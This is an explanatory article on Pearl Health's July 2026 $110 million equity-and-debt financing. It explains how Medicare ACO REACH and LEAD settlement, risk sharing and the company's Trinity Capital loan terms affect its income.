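# Pearl Health's $110 million financing and its AI platform for Medicare value-based care

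## The July 2026 financing and the company behind it

Pearl Health is a New York company that helps medical practices and health systems take financial responsibility for the cost of their Medicare patients' care. In July 2026 it raised $110 million, made up of $50 million in equity and a $60 million credit facility that it can borrow from. Axios first reported the financing on July 7 in its Pro subscription service, citing Pearl's co-founder and chief executive, Michael Kopko. Pearl Health (2026) announced it in a press release the next morning.

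Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the equity financing. The other equity investors were Viking Global Investors, an investment manager; AlleyCorp, the New York firm where Pearl began; and Ulysses Capital. Trinity Capital, a Nasdaq-listed lender based in Phoenix, led only the debt. *Pearl Health Secures $110M to Scale AI-Driven Value-Based Care Platform for Medicare* (Pennic, 2026) describes Andreessen Horowitz and Trinity as leading the whole $110 million, but *Pearl Health Raises $110 Million* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised Pearl on the deal, separates the equity from the debt, as Pearl does. More than half of the $110 million is debt, and Pearl will owe interest on whatever it borrows, regardless of its patients' costs.

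### Medicare and financial risk

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. It covers more than 70 million people and costs over $1 trillion a year. In Traditional Medicare, also called Original Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private health plans a monthly amount per member to cover that member's care. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, runs both. Pearl built its business in Traditional Medicare.

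Traditional Medicare pays most doctors under fee-for-service, with a separate payment for each visit, test or procedure, so a practice earns more by doing more. If a doctor's phone call keeps a patient out of hospital, Medicare saves the price of the stay and the doctor gets none of the savings. Agarwala (2021) described an alternative in *Investing in Pearl Health*, when Andreessen Horowitz first invested in the company. Instead of getting through 22 separately billable encounters a day, a primary care doctor would receive a monthly fee per patient, plus a share of the gain or loss on the patient's total cost of care. The doctor could then spend an hour at one patient's home or send another a text message without losing income. Agarwala, a physician and a partner at the firm, estimated that primary care accounts for less than 5% of medical spending but influences more than 80% of the costs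 that follow from it. Both figures come from an investor explaining an investment, and the 80% in particular depends on what counts as influence.

Value-based care contracts tie providers' pay to the quality and total cost of their patients' care. Traditional Medicare usually does this through accountable care organizations (ACOs), groups of providers that are jointly responsible for the cost and quality of care for a defined set of Medicare patients. CMS sets a spending target, called the benchmark. When the patients' care costs less than the target, the ACO can keep part of the difference. In the more demanding programs, it must also pay back part of any overrun, an obligation called downside risk.

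A small practice has good reason to fear downside risk. Pearl's figures for July 2026 imply about $14,000 of care per patient per year, so a doctor with 200 such patients would be responsible for about $2.8 million of spending, most of it at hospitals and specialists' offices that the doctor does not run. A few long hospital stays could wipe out a year's savings. Across roughly 200,000 patients, such bad luck mostly averages out, and a company with capital can absorb the remaining risk. Pearl Health's *The 43-State View* (2026) reports that, in the company's experience, few organizations accept downside risk before they have a record of savings, and many smaller groups feel they can do so safely only by joining a health system or a firm such as Pearl. Kopko told Chowdhry in *Pearl Health*, an undated interview, that Pearl takes on some of the downside risk alongside its clients. He also said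 that most providers do not know which of Medicare's risk programs fits their patients, so Pearl models the options with them.

Pearl has an interest in describing the market this way, but people outside the company describe it similarly. Barr (2026) argues in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act* that CMS is adding downside risk faster than many practices can build the data and measurement systems to handle it, and that this mismatch is a significant reason for value-based care's mixed results so far. Writing for the American Medical Association, Henry (2025) reported in *CMS launches modernized physician ACO model* that ACO programs have typically failed to engage small, independent and rural practices.

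### Founding and earlier rounds

Before Pearl Health, Kopko worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, then became an early employee of the health insurer Oscar Health and rose to vice president. According to Columbia Business School's *Michael Kopko ’09*, he built Oscar's sales and network functions and helped take it public. The experience soured him on how American health care makes money. In the post announcing Pearl's first large round (Pearl Health, 2021), he said he had expected an intelligent, connected system but found one that steered people toward hospital beds and expensive services because it made money when people were sick.

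In 2020 he met Ankit Patel and Jeffrey De Flavio, who were already working on a company to help physicians manage risk in Direct Contracting, the Medicare program that CMS later renamed ACO REACH. Pennic (2021) noted in *Pearl Health Raises $18M to Support Independent Primary Care Physicians* that Patel had worked at CMS's Innovation Center and at the insurer Clover Health, and that De Flavio, a doctor, had founded the company Groups: Recover Together. Steven Duque, Pearl's chief business officer, names a fourth co-founder, Kevin Ryan of AlleyCorp, in AlleyWatch's *Pearl Health Raises $50M to Help Providers Succeed in Value-Based Medicare Care* (2026). The company launched in November 2020.

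Pearl first pitched itself to individual doctors, offering each a fixed monthly payment per patient and a share of savings in proportion to that doctor's own results. Kopko contrasted this with ACOs run by administrators, in which he said doctors became "aggregated widgets". Pearl's client list has since shifted toward large organizations and now includes University of Vermont Health, MDX Hawaii and the Florida system BayCare. In January 2026, Accountable Health Partners and Pearl Health (2026) announced a partnership covering a network of more than 3,500 providers with ties to the University of Rochester Medical Center.

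Pearl Health has raised money four times. Dealroom's *Pearl Health*, an entry in a commercial database of start-ups, lists a $2 million seed round first. The Series A followed in September 2021. In January 2023 Pearl Health (2023) announced a $75 million Series B, of which $55 million was equity and the rest was a line of credit that the company expected to receive. SiliconANGLE's *Pearl Health, which uses data science to power value-based healthcare, raises $75M* (2023) identified the company as Latitude Health Inc., a name that anyone searching public records from that period may need. The 2026 release uses Pearl Health, Inc.

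| Round | Date | Equity | Credit | Who led the equity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Before September 2021 | $2 million | None listed | Not listed | Dealroom |
| Series A | September 2021 | $18 million | None listed | Andreessen Horowitz | Pennic |
| Series B | January 2023 | $55 million | $20 million, expected | Andreessen Horowitz and Viking Global | Pearl Health |
| Series C | July 2026 | $50 million | $60 million | Andreessen Horowitz | Pearl Health |

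The equity column adds up to $125 million, the total Axios reported. Its sum through the 2023 round is within half a million dollars of the $75.5 million in equity that AlleyWatch reported after that round. Credit's share of the announced financing rose from about a quarter in 2023 to 55% in 2026.

Trade reports disagree about what to call the latest round. Venture investors letter a start-up's rounds in order, and Pennic calls this one Series B, while Axios and Duque call it Series C. Pearl's release gives it no letter. Series C must be right, because Pearl closed a Series B in 2023, and Cooley lists that round among its earlier work for the company.

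Andreessen Horowitz has led or jointly led every round since 2021, when it took a seat on Pearl's board. In the 2026 release, Agarwala says Pearl "has demonstrated" better patient outcomes and meaningful savings. The statement comes from a part-owner of Pearl, and the release cites no study or government result to support it.

### Size, and what Pearl keeps private

In February 2026 Pearl Health (2026) reported about 275,000 aligned beneficiaries (Medicare patients whose costs count toward a particular ACO), 64% more than a year earlier, and about $3.4 billion in spending under its management. In July the company reported over 250,000 patients, more than 10,000 providers in over 40 states, and $3.6 billion in spending under its management. Because "over 250,000" is only a minimum, the two patient counts don't show whether the number rose or fell between February and July.

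The provider count is less reliable. Pearl reported more than 8,000 providers in March, more than 5,000 in a June hiring post, and more than 10,000 in July. It does not define "provider" in any of these places. One count may include only primary care doctors and another everyone in a client's network, so the number is a poor measure of growth.

Pearl's figures for managed spending also differ between sources. The July release says it went from $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion over three years, while Kopko gave $1.1 billion, $2.4 billion and $3.4 billion in the Chowdhry interview. Managed spending slightly more than doubled by the release's figures and tripled by Kopko's. Pearl has not explained the gap, but both series are annualized, meaning that Pearl scales a current rate up to a full year, and a different starting date might account for it.

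Managed spending is what Medicare pays for the patients' care, including hospital stays, operations, scans and office visits. It is not Pearl's revenue, and most of it goes to hospitals, specialists and other providers outside primary care. Pearl's income depends on the much smaller difference between the spending target and actual spending. In the 2023 AlleyWatch interview, Kopko described the arrangement with practices as one of shared risk and outcomes, with no fee. On $3.6 billion of managed spending, each percentage point of savings is worth $36 million before CMS, the practices and Pearl divide it, and each point of overspending is a loss of the same size. The $500 million in gross savings that Pearl projects is also a total before anyone takes a share, so it isn't revenue either.

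Pearl says it became profitable in 2025, but it has not published the amount of the profit or said whether it means net income or a looser measure that leaves out interest and other costs. It also has not disclosed its revenue or its valuation in the 2026 financing, which it does not have to do as a private company. Dealroom estimates revenue of $9 million in 2022 and $30.5 million in 2023, and a valuation of €200 million to €300 million as of January 2023. These estimates predate most of Pearl's growth, but they suggest that it had tens of millions in revenue shortly before it managed more than a billion dollars in spending. Kopko puts the staff at roughly 135 people.

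### What the money is for

Pearl says it will use the money for its AI platform, more partnerships with health systems and payers, expansion into Medicare Advantage, and "new risk offerings". It has not said how much will go to each, or which of them the loan will fund.

The money for the platform goes mainly to two products. Performance Intelligence answers plain-language questions about the cost, quality and use of patients' care. Care Orchestration uses AI agents to automate scheduling, follow-up after hospital stays and patient outreach. In July, Pearl described the agents as still in development, so they contributed little or nothing to the results it had reported by then.

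Kopko said in Fierce Healthcare's *Pearl Health banks $110M in fresh funding* that Pearl is moving into Medicare Advantage because enrollment in the private plans keeps growing and clients want one set of tools for all their Medicare patients. He conceded that the plans have needs that Traditional Medicare does not, including closer integration with claims data and stronger support for risk adjustment, the system that pays more for patients with more serious recorded illness. In 2023 he was already saying that Pearl would work increasingly with Medicare Advantage plans, but three years later he still spoke of "entering" that market. The new risk offerings remain undefined. Kopko told Chowdhry that Pearl is building toward $5 billion to $7 billion in total managed spending.

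Pearl is raising money in a crowded field. MedCity News' *Pearl Health Lands $110M to Support Value-Based Care for Medicare Patients* names Aledade and Astrana Health as similar companies. Strive Health, a kidney care company, raised $300 million in equity and $250 million in debt in September 2025. Aledade secured a $500 million credit facility that December, and Honest Health, which also supports Medicare programs, raised $140 million in February 2026. Pearl's deal is smaller than any of these, and its reliance on borrowing is not unusual.

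Pearl has announced no further financing since July. In September it added Focus Areas, a feature that ranks the improvements each practice could make, and its other posts have mostly been essays on Medicare policy. A bigger change will come on December 31, 2026, when the government ends ACO REACH, the renamed program that Pearl's founders designed the company around. The successor program, the Long-term Enhanced ACO Design model (LEAD), starts the next day. According to CMS, each ACO in LEAD will choose between sharing the risk on its patients' costs and taking on all of it.

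## How Medicare turns lower spending into income

Pearl's income from Traditional Medicare depends on a yearly calculation in which CMS compares each ACO's actual spending with its benchmark. Pearl's software and advice can raise this income only by lowering spending, raising the benchmark or improving a quality score.

Pearl owns two ACOs that joined ACO REACH in 2023. CMS's *ACO REACH Model List of PY 2026 Participants* (2026) lists Pearl Network under the Global option, in which an ACO receives all the savings and bears all the losses, and Pearl Primary Care Network under the Professional option, in which it shares half of each. Together they cover 34 states and the District of Columbia. Pearl reports working in more than 40 states, so some of its business is probably outside ACO REACH.

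### One year in ACO REACH

The year starts with a list of patients. CMS aligns most patients by using Medicare claims to identify the practice that provides most of their primary care. Patients can also align themselves by choosing a doctor. Alignment doesn't enroll anyone in a health plan, and patients can still see any doctor who accepts Medicare.

CMS sets the benchmark before the year begins. It combines what the ACO's patients cost in past years with spending in their region, adds the growth it projects in national spending per person, and adjusts for the patients' risk scores. If CMS relies more on the ACO's own history, an ACO with expensive patients can earn money by lowering their costs, whereas relying more on regional spending lets an ACO whose patients already cost less than their neighbors earn money without changing anything.

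According to CMS's *PY2024 Financial Settlement Overview*, which explains how CMS calculated payments for that year, CMS may revise the benchmark afterward if spending on comparable patients nationwide grew more than one percentage point faster or slower than projected. The ACO absorbs the whole revision up to 4% of the benchmark and half of any revision between 4% and 8%, and CMS absorbs the rest. An ACO can therefore spend less than its original benchmark and still owe money if costs nationwide grew more slowly than CMS expected.

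During the year, most providers bill Medicare for each service as usual. For the ACO's own primary care practices, however, CMS reduces payments on primary care claims and sends the ACO a fixed monthly amount instead, an arrangement called primary care capitation. *Capitation and Payment Mechanisms*, a guide from the actuarial firm Wakely, puts the reduction at 20% to 100% in 2024 and 100% in 2025 and 2026. Both of Pearl's ACOs also use the Advanced Payment Option, under which CMS pays monthly estimates for other services and corrects them against actual claims after the year ends.

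An ACO can ask for a larger primary care payment, but CMS takes back the full increase at settlement. Wakely advises ACOs to treat the same feature in LEAD as an interest-free loan of 12 to 18 months. The regular monthly payments also count as spending when CMS calculates the ACO's savings or losses, so they give a practice steadier cash but don't create savings by themselves.

CMS explains settlement using an illustrative ACO whose patients' care costs $135.8 million. Providers with no tie to the ACO receive $91.4 million of that.

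CMS settles each year's accounts the following summer, using claims paid through March 31. An ACO that wants its money sooner can choose a provisional settlement, targeted for February 28. CMS adjusts the provisional settlement later because it relies on incomplete claims and a placeholder quality score.

At settlement, CMS first lowers a Global ACO's benchmark by a fixed percentage, called the discount. Without the discount, Medicare would get none of the savings, because a Global ACO keeps everything it saves against its benchmark. A Professional ACO has no discount because it already shares its savings with CMS.

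The discount is 3% for 2024 and 3.5% for 2025 and 2026, according to the CMS settlement rules. Those rules determine the payments and include a full calculation at 3%. A footnote in the CMS participant list gives 2% for 2024, but it belongs to a table that had no 2024 results yet, so its wording may come from an earlier year.

Both kinds of ACO also face a quality withhold. In 2024, CMS held back 2% of the benchmark and returned it in proportion to a quality score, so an ACO that scored 95% lost 0.1% of its benchmark. An ACO that showed neither enough improvement nor sustained high performance could earn back at most half of the withhold. The best performers could also receive a bonus.

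The remainder is the ACO's saving or loss, which CMS divides using bands called risk corridors. In 2024 a Global ACO kept all savings, and bore all losses, up to 25% of its adjusted benchmark. Its share of amounts beyond that fell in steps to 50%, 25% and finally 10%. A Professional ACO had a 50% share of the first 5%, 35% of the next 5%, 15% of the 5% after that and 5% of anything beyond. A Professional ACO could therefore keep at most half of its savings, and less if they exceeded 5% of the benchmark.

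Corridors limit the total result, while optional stop-loss protection covers individual patients with extreme costs. CMS predicts what each patient will cost and covers part of any spending that exceeds the prediction by more than a set amount. In one of its examples, a patient predicted to cost $100,000 costs $500,000, and the set amount is $150,000. The ACO absorbs the first $150,000 of the $400,000 excess. CMS covers 80% of the next $150,000 and all of the last $100,000, for a total of $220,000. In return, CMS adds a charge to the ACO's spending at settlement, about 2% of expected costs in its illustrative ACO. Stop-loss does not help when thousands of ordinary patients each cost 3% more than expected.

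CMS also requires each ACO to guarantee that it can pay any losses, using money in escrow, a line of credit or a surety bond (an insurer's promise to pay). For an ACO with the payment options that Pearl's two ACOs have chosen, the 2024 requirement was 4% of the benchmark, or $4 million for every $100 million. The guarantee must cover every year that CMS has not yet settled, so an ACO may need to cover two years at once for several months of each year. It can avoid the overlap by choosing provisional settlement and promptly paying any loss. A company that runs ACOs therefore needs capital or credit even in years when its ACOs save money.

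### A worked example

Suppose an ACO has 10,000 patients and a benchmark of $14,000 each, close to Pearl's average spending per patient. The total benchmark is $140 million. The table applies the 2024 rules to two possible years, one in which the patients' care costs $131 million and one in which it costs $143 million.

| | Global | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $140 million | $140 million |
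| Discount | $4.2 million | None |
| Target after discount | $135.8 million | $140 million |
| ACO's result if patients cost $131 million | Gains $4.8 million | Gains $4.2 million |
| Medicare's result at $131 million | Gains $4.2 million | Gains $4.8 million |
| ACO's result if patients cost $143 million | Loses $7.2 million | Loses $1.5 million |
| Medicare's result at $143 million | Gains $4.2 million | Loses $1.5 million |

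The Professional ACO gets less than half of the $9 million difference because of the corridors. It keeps half of the first $7 million (5% of the benchmark) and 35% of the remaining $2 million. In the good year, each 1% change in the Global ACO's patient costs changes its gain by about $1.3 million, or more than a quarter. Medicare collects the Global discount in both years. When patients cost $3 million more than the original benchmark, the ACO pays Medicare that $3 million plus the $4.2 million discount.

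The Global option pays more than the Professional option only when savings are large. With a 3% discount, a Global ACO earns more once spending falls about 5.8% below the benchmark. With the 3.5% discount of 2025 and 2026, spending must fall about 6.5% below it. At 3.5%, an ACO that saves 4% keeps 0.5% of its benchmark under the Global option and 2% under the Professional option. The Professional option also leaves it with far less to lose in a bad year.

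Gross savings are the benchmark minus actual spending, which is $9 million in the example. Net savings are the part one party keeps, which is $4.8 million for the Global ACO and $4.2 million for Medicare. The CMS settlement rules, however, use "gross savings" for the amount left after the discount and quality adjustment. Public totals may be gross or net. *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* (LaPointe, 2026) reports $7.4 billion in total savings for the Shared Savings Program in 2025, of which $2.5 billion went back to Medicare. *Soon-to-expire ACO REACH generates more savings for Medicare* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports $988 million in net savings to Medicare from ACO REACH in 2024.

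The example assumes a perfect quality score and leaves out several adjustments. The largest is the correction for national spending growth. If CMS cut the benchmark by 2% for that reason, the Global ACO's $4.8 million gain would shrink to about $2.1 million with no change in its patients' care. Risk scores and an adjustment for patients from underserved communities can each raise or lower the benchmark. The example also omits stop-loss, the bonus for high performers, and sequestration (a federal budget cut that takes 2% of the payment). It doesn't subtract the cost of staff, software and borrowing, or the share that goes to the practices.

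### How Pearl and its practices share the result

CMS settles with the ACO as a whole and doesn't calculate a separate payment for each practice. A practice that lowered its patients' costs could belong to an ACO that lost money overall, and Pearl's contract with the practice has to specify what happens then. To keep its original promise to pay doctors according to their own results, Pearl has to run its own version of CMS's calculation for each practice.

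The monthly payments are the most predictable part of the arrangement. Pearl Health's *ACO REACH 2026 Program Updates*, a guide for participating practices, describes primary care capitation as stable revenue and says the monthly payments will continue unchanged. Most of this money is not extra income, because it replaces fees the doctors would otherwise have billed.

Shared savings come on top of the monthly payments, and Kopko has said Pearl also takes on part of the downside risk. The guide doesn't give percentages for dividing gains or losses, but it says practices earn savings "from the first dollar", meaning CMS sets no minimum they must save before receiving anything. For a practice in the Global ACO, that holds only after the discount, which gives Medicare the first 3.5% of savings in 2026.

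In the worked example, the Global ACO gains $480 per patient in the good year and loses $720 per patient in the bad one. For a doctor with 200 of these patients, that is a gain of $96,000 or a loss of $144,000 before Pearl and the practice divide it. CMS's *Long-Term Enhanced ACO Design (LEAD) Model Payment Factsheet* uses an example practice that earns $500 a year in fees per Medicare patient, or $100,000 for 200 patients. On those figures, the doctor could lose more than a year's Medicare fees in a bad year, depending on how much of the loss Pearl covers.

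Because Pearl owned two ACOs, it could match the level of risk to each practice. Pearl Health's *The LEAD RFA is Here* (2026), a post by its chief operating officer, Gabriel Drapos, explains that practices could "graduate" from the Professional ACO to the Global one as their savings grew. A practice could start with half the exposure and move up once it expected to save more than the break-even point. Pearl also told practices that it would contact any group likely to do better in another program.

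### Tighter rules and a smaller program

CMS made ACO REACH less generous in the program's last two years. In 2025, the Global discount rose from 3% to 3.5%. On May 21 of that year, CMS announced further changes for 2026. Its *2026 Medicare Accountable Care Organization Initiatives Participation Highlights* says these changes will lower the program's net spending.

CMS raised the quality withhold from 2% to 5% of the benchmark and narrowed the band in which a Global ACO keeps all its savings from 25% of the benchmark to 10%. It also gave regional spending less weight in every benchmark and tightened its limit on rising risk scores. Pearl Health, which told its practices about the changes, reasonably expected the narrower band to have a negligible effect because few groups save more than 10%. It also expected most high-performing groups to earn more as Global ACOs than in programs that split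 savings from the start, but at the 3.5% discount, earning more requires savings above about 6.5%.

The higher withhold has more effect on an ordinary ACO. With the same $140 million benchmark and $131 million in spending, but a quality score of 80%, the Global ACO would gain about $4.2 million under the 2024 rules and $2.7 million under the 2026 rules, about a third less. A Professional ACO would gain about $3.7 million in 2026, so the Global option would pay less while carrying more risk. Pearl argued that its clients were well placed because its alerts aim to prevent unplanned hospital stays, which two of the four quality measures count.

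ACO REACH shrank as its rules tightened, from 103 ACOs and 2.5 million patients in 2025 to 74 ACOs and 1.7 million patients in 2026, according to the CMS participant list. Sixty-five of the remaining ACOs chose the Global option, and nine, including one of Pearl's, chose Professional. The list doesn't include reasons for the departures, but stricter terms and the program's approaching end both gave ACOs reason to leave.

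Many of them may have moved to the Medicare Shared Savings Program, the much larger ACO program that began in 2012. According to CMS's *2026 Shared Savings Program Fast Facts*, that program grew from 476 to 511 ACOs and from 11.2 million to 12.6 million patients over the same period. The gain of 1.4 million patients exceeds ACO REACH's loss of 800,000, but the totals don't show how many patients switched programs.

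Pearl grew while its main program shrank. If all 275,000 patients it reported in February 2026 were in ACO REACH, they would be about one in six of the patients left in the program. The participant list doesn't include patient numbers for individual ACOs, so the true share could be smaller.

### LEAD and the Shared Savings Program

LEAD will run for ten years, until December 31, 2036. The table compares its main terms with those of ACO REACH and the Shared Savings Program.

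| | ACO REACH in 2026 | LEAD in 2027 | Shared Savings Program in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ends December 31, 2026 | Ten years | Continuing |
| Benchmark | Past and regional spending | Spending in 2024–2026, with adjustments | Mainly past spending, with adjustments |
| Highest-risk option | 100% of savings and losses, after a 3.5% discount | 100% of savings and losses, after a discount of 1.75% or 3% | Shared with CMS |
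| Lower-risk option | 50% of savings and losses | 60% of savings, 50% of losses | Some ACOs bear no losses |
| Who can take part | ACOs already in the program | New and experienced ACOs that CMS accepts | Medicare providers that form or join an ACO |

CMS's *Program Guidance & Specifications* describes a path in the Shared Savings Program on which an ACO starts with a share of savings and no responsibility for losses, then takes on more risk in steps. In 2026, 24% of the program's ACOs were not responsible for losses, while 58% were in ENHANCED, its highest-risk track. Under LEAD, ACOs are responsible for losses in every option.

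LEAD's largest change is to the benchmark. In many ACO programs, CMS periodically recalculates the benchmark from recent years, so an ACO that lowers spending faces a lower target later. LEAD uses 2024, 2025 and 2026 as its base years for the full decade. For an ACO new to these programs, 2026 counts for 60% of the baseline, 2025 for 30% and 2024 for 10%. For an experienced ACO, the three years count equally, so a single year of unusually low spending reduces the benchmark less.

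CMS then updates the baseline each year for growth in costs. Two-thirds of the update comes from actual national and regional growth and one-third from a projection. If actual spending grows more slowly than projected, the projection raises the benchmark and leaves the ACO more room to save. CMS limits the difference to 0.3 percentage points above actual growth and 0.2 below it in 2027, widening to 1.5 above and 1.0 below by 2031. Wakely's *LEAD Model Updates* (2026) notes that CMS first proposed to fix the projection in advance but now plans to revise it every year, so large errors are less likely to build up.

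Two adjustments can raise the benchmark further. One adds half of the difference when a Global ACO's patients cost less than the regional average. CMS's payment factsheet gives the example of a health system with 30,000 patients whose spending is already 3% below its region's. The adjustment adds $5.8 million to the benchmark, and the system earns $8.1 million in shared savings. Without the adjustment, the same spending would earn it less than $3 million. Most of the payment in this example therefore rewards the system for spending less than its region before LEAD began.

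The other adjustment credits experienced ACOs for savings in the base years, because those savings lowered their baseline. Its terms could limit what Pearl receives. According to Wakely, at least 40% of the practices in the LEAD ACO must have belonged to the earlier ACO. CMS averages the results over three years, including any losses, and reduces the credit if the ACO has grown. An ACO that doubles in size gets half as much per patient. Pearl has added patients quickly, so it would lose part of any credit.

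CMS's *LEAD Alignment and Financial Methodology Paper* (2026) sets out the payment terms. The Professional option originally gave ACOs 50% of savings, but CMS raised this to 60% in July 2026 and left their share of losses at 50%. Those shares apply to savings or losses of up to 10% of the benchmark, compared with 5% in ACO REACH. Under the Global option, ACOs keep all savings and cover all losses up to 15% of the benchmark. The quality withhold is 3%, compared with 5% in ACO REACH in 2026.

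The Global discount depends on how an ACO's spending compares with its region's average. It is 3% every year for ACOs that spend less than the average, while for those that spend more it starts at 1.75% in 2027 and rises to 3% by 2032. Higher-spending ACOs can also receive monthly payments equal to 1.5% of the benchmark. They don't have to repay this money, and CMS leaves it out of the settlement. CMS offers these terms to attract ACOs with the most room to cut costs.

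CMS's *LEAD Model Overview* describes a program open to organizations new to ACOs and to current ACO REACH participants. Practices join under their tax identification numbers, as in the Shared Savings Program. An ACO can choose Professional and move to Global after four years, but an experienced ACO that starts in Global cannot move back. An ACO that leaves after only one year loses 2% of that year's benchmark, or $2.8 million in the worked example before the sharing rules apply.

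### Pearl's income after ACO REACH

Pearl prepared to work in LEAD, but its public statements do not establish that it joined. In February 2026, Pearl Health called itself "well-positioned" to support providers in LEAD, the Shared Savings Program and Medicare Advantage. On its *Get Started* page, Pearl set July as the target for giving practices LEAD forecasts, using work from the actuarial firm Milliman. CMS (2026) set an application deadline of May 17, and the *LEAD Model Details Webinar* (2026) from NAACOS, the ACOs' trade association, listed participant selection for early summer. Even an application would not show that Pearl joined, because CMS's *LEAD Tech FAQs* describes applications as non-binding.

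If Pearl takes part, the new terms favor the Professional option more than the old ones did. The next table applies both sets of rules to the same $140 million benchmark, again assuming a perfect quality score.

| Rules | Global, patients cost $131 million | Professional, patients cost $131 million | Global, patients cost $143 million | Professional, patients cost $143 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
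| ACO REACH, 2026 | +$4.1 million | +$4.2 million | −$7.9 million | −$1.5 million |
| LEAD, 2027, lower-spending ACO | +$4.8 million | +$5.4 million | −$7.2 million | −$1.5 million |
| LEAD, 2027, higher-spending ACO | +$6.6 million | +$5.4 million | −$5.5 million | −$1.5 million |

Global pays more than Professional only when savings exceed 7.5% of the benchmark for a lower-spending ACO, or about 4.4% for a higher-spending ACO in 2027. CMS planned to give each ACO a preliminary spending category in December 2026 and a final one in May 2027, so Pearl would begin 2027 without knowing for certain which terms apply. The first benchmark report that includes all of 2026's claims also comes out in May.

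The benchmark could matter more than any of these percentages. The table holds it at $140 million, but LEAD calculates it differently. A benchmark 2% lower would reduce a Global ACO's result by about $2.7 million. In April, Pearl Health warned practices against trusting early forecasts because no existing model captured the new formula. Pearl's LEAD income is therefore hard to predict, even if its patients' care costs exactly what it expects.

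LEAD also reduces Pearl's flexibility. A practice cannot switch between ACOs owned by the same company within a three-year period, which makes it much harder for practices to start in Pearl's Professional ACO and later move to its Global one. Pearl would have to judge more accurately at the start how much risk each practice can bear. Pearl and the practice would both give up income if the practice took on too little risk, while too much could lead to losses that last for years.

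If Pearl is not in LEAD's first group, it would have to rely on the Shared Savings Program and Medicare Advantage until it got another chance to apply. CMS expects to reopen applications but has given no details. Unlike the Global option, the Shared Savings Program would not let Pearl keep all the savings, though some of its practices could avoid losses altogether.

In either case, the old program, ACO REACH, will affect Pearl's cash for some time. CMS will make the final settlement for the program's last year in the summer of 2027 and can hold the financial guarantee until the end of 2028. LEAD requires its own guarantee by December 31, 2026, equal to 2% of the previous year's spending for a Professional ACO and 2.5% for a Global one, or more if the ACO takes the larger monthly payments. A company moving from ACO REACH to LEAD would have to support both guarantees at once. It would not receive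 its first shared savings from LEAD until early 2028 if it chose provisional settlement, or the third quarter of 2028 otherwise.

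## The equity, the loan and what the borrowing costs

A company that sells shares never has to repay the money, but the buyers are entitled to part of any future profit or sale price. Borrowing leaves ownership unchanged, but the company must pay interest and repay the loan by a fixed date. If the company fails, its lenders collect before its shareholders do.

Suppose investors pay $50 million for a tenth of a company. If it later sells for $1 billion, they receive $100 million, and if it fails, they probably lose their whole investment. A lender that provides $50 million for five years at 12% collects $30 million in interest and gets its $50 million back, whether the company is worth $1 billion or just enough to cover the debt. Founders give up less by borrowing if the company does well, but the company owes the payments even if it does badly. Because Pearl hasn't disclosed its valuation,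 the cost of its equity isn't public.

### Why Pearl would borrow

Pearl pays for staff and software all year, but if a doctor keeps a patient out of hospital in January 2026, the savings may not bring in cash until CMS settles the year in the summer of 2027. Credit can cover the gap. The Global ACO in the earlier worked example gained $4.8 million, and borrowing that sum for six months at 12% would cost about $290,000.

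CMS also requires guarantees against losses, which tie up more money. At the 2024 rate of 4%, a guarantee covering all the spending Pearl manages would come to about $144 million, more than twice the credit facility. ACO REACH probably doesn't cover all of Pearl's business, which would make the actual requirement smaller. Pearl also doesn't have to meet it in cash.

Borrowing cash at 12% and putting it in escrow to meet the requirement would cost 0.48% of the benchmark each year, less any interest the escrow account earned. Under the 2026 rules, a Global ACO that saves 4% keeps only 0.5% of its benchmark, so the interest could use up nearly all of its gain.

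A loan also gives less protection against losses than equity. Pearl could use borrowed money to pay CMS on time after a bad year, but it would owe its lender the same sum plus interest. Money from shareholders can cover the loss permanently.

Pearl hasn't said it borrowed for either of these reasons. Duque, its chief business officer, told AlleyWatch that the capital would let the company "supercharge" its spending on Performance Intelligence and Care Orchestration. The part of the loan with public terms suits that spending at least as well as it suits a seasonal cash shortage, because the lender advanced it all on one day and it runs for five years.

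### The terms of the loan

Trinity is a business development company, a type of investment company that finances smaller businesses. Trinity Capital's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter ending June 30 lists an $18.5 million loan to Pearl. Trinity made the loan on June 17, three weeks before Pearl announced the financing, and it is due on July 1, 2031.

The loan is secured, so Trinity has a claim on particular assets if Pearl doesn't pay. The schedule of investments doesn't describe those assets.

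Pearl pays a variable interest rate set 5.3 percentage points above prime, the benchmark US banks use for loans to their most creditworthy business customers. Prime was 6.75% on June 30, so the rate would be 12.05%. Trinity appears to round its figures to one decimal place, and the actual margin is probably 5.25 points, which would make the rate exactly 12%.

The loan also has a floor of 12.0%, the lowest rate Pearl can pay however far prime falls. Because Pearl started at or very near that floor, a one-point fall in prime would save it almost nothing, while a one-point rise would add about $185,000 a year in interest on the $18.5 million.

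When the loan ends, Pearl owes an end-of-term payment of 2.0%, or $370,000, on top of the principal. It owes this even if it repays early, which would raise the yearly cost. Over the full five years, the payment adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to the 12% interest. If Pearl repaid after one year, the payment would add two points, for a cost of 14% before any prepayment fee.

Trinity also received warrants, which give it the right to buy 1,029,339 of Pearl's common shares at $0.22 each until June 17, 2036. Buying them all would cost about $226,000. Trinity's board valued the warrants at $205,000 on June 30, using its own estimates because Pearl's shares have no market price. If the shares were worth $2.22 in 2036, Trinity could buy them all at $0.22 each and make about $2.1 million. Trinity would let the warrants expire if the shares were worth less than $0.22.

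Warrants usually add little to a lender's return, but a few bring large gains. Trinity paid $1.1 million for its warrants in Whoop, a maker of fitness trackers, and valued them at $14.8 million in June. It valued many other warrants at zero in the same filing.

The $0.22 price isn't enough to work out what Pearl is worth, because Pearl hasn't published its number of shares. Venture investors also usually buy preferred shares, which pay out before common shares when a company is sold or closed, so a preferred share can be worth much more than a common one.

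### What the borrowing costs

The table shows the cost of the $18.5 million loan and of the full $60 million, if Pearl borrowed all of it on the same terms. The calculations use a constant 12% rate, with no principal repaid until the end. Gradual repayment would reduce the interest, but the schedule doesn't give repayment dates.

| | $18.5 million | $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Interest each year | $2.22 million | $7.2 million |
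| Interest over five years | $11.1 million | $36 million |
| End-of-term payment | $370,000 | $1.2 million |
| Total cost over five years | $11.5 million | $37.2 million |

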